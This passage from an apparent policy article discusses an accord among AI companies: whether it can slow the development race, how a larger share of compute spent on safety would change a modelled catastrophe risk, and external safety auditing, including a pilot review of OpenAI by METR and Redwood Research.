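The accord sets no limit on speed, and Gan concludes that it will not slow the race because each company still gains as much as before by going faster. The audits could still reduce the danger by leading companies to put more effort into safety. In the main scenario, raising the share of computing power that every company devotes to safety research from 5 to 25 percent would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 percent. That would be a large improvement, but a common pace would achieve much more, and the accord doesn't require companies to devote anything close to 25 percent.

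The signatories also probably could not use their meetings to agree on a slower pace. The accord mentions standards and best practices but not delay, and thezvi acknowledges that an agreement on pace might still be illegal. Trump had invited Amodei to dinner shortly before the signing and said beforehand that he would argue for going ahead and winning.

Outside auditing has advanced the most since then, again under government pressure. The SI Force set a deadline of December 31 for one of the accord's four measures, hiring external safety auditors. METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI in a pilot earlier in the year, so that review doesn't fulfil Altman's promise, but it shows what outsiders with access can find. The September promises will have changed something if evaluators with similar access are working before the next major release and can publish their objections when the company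 would rather go ahead.
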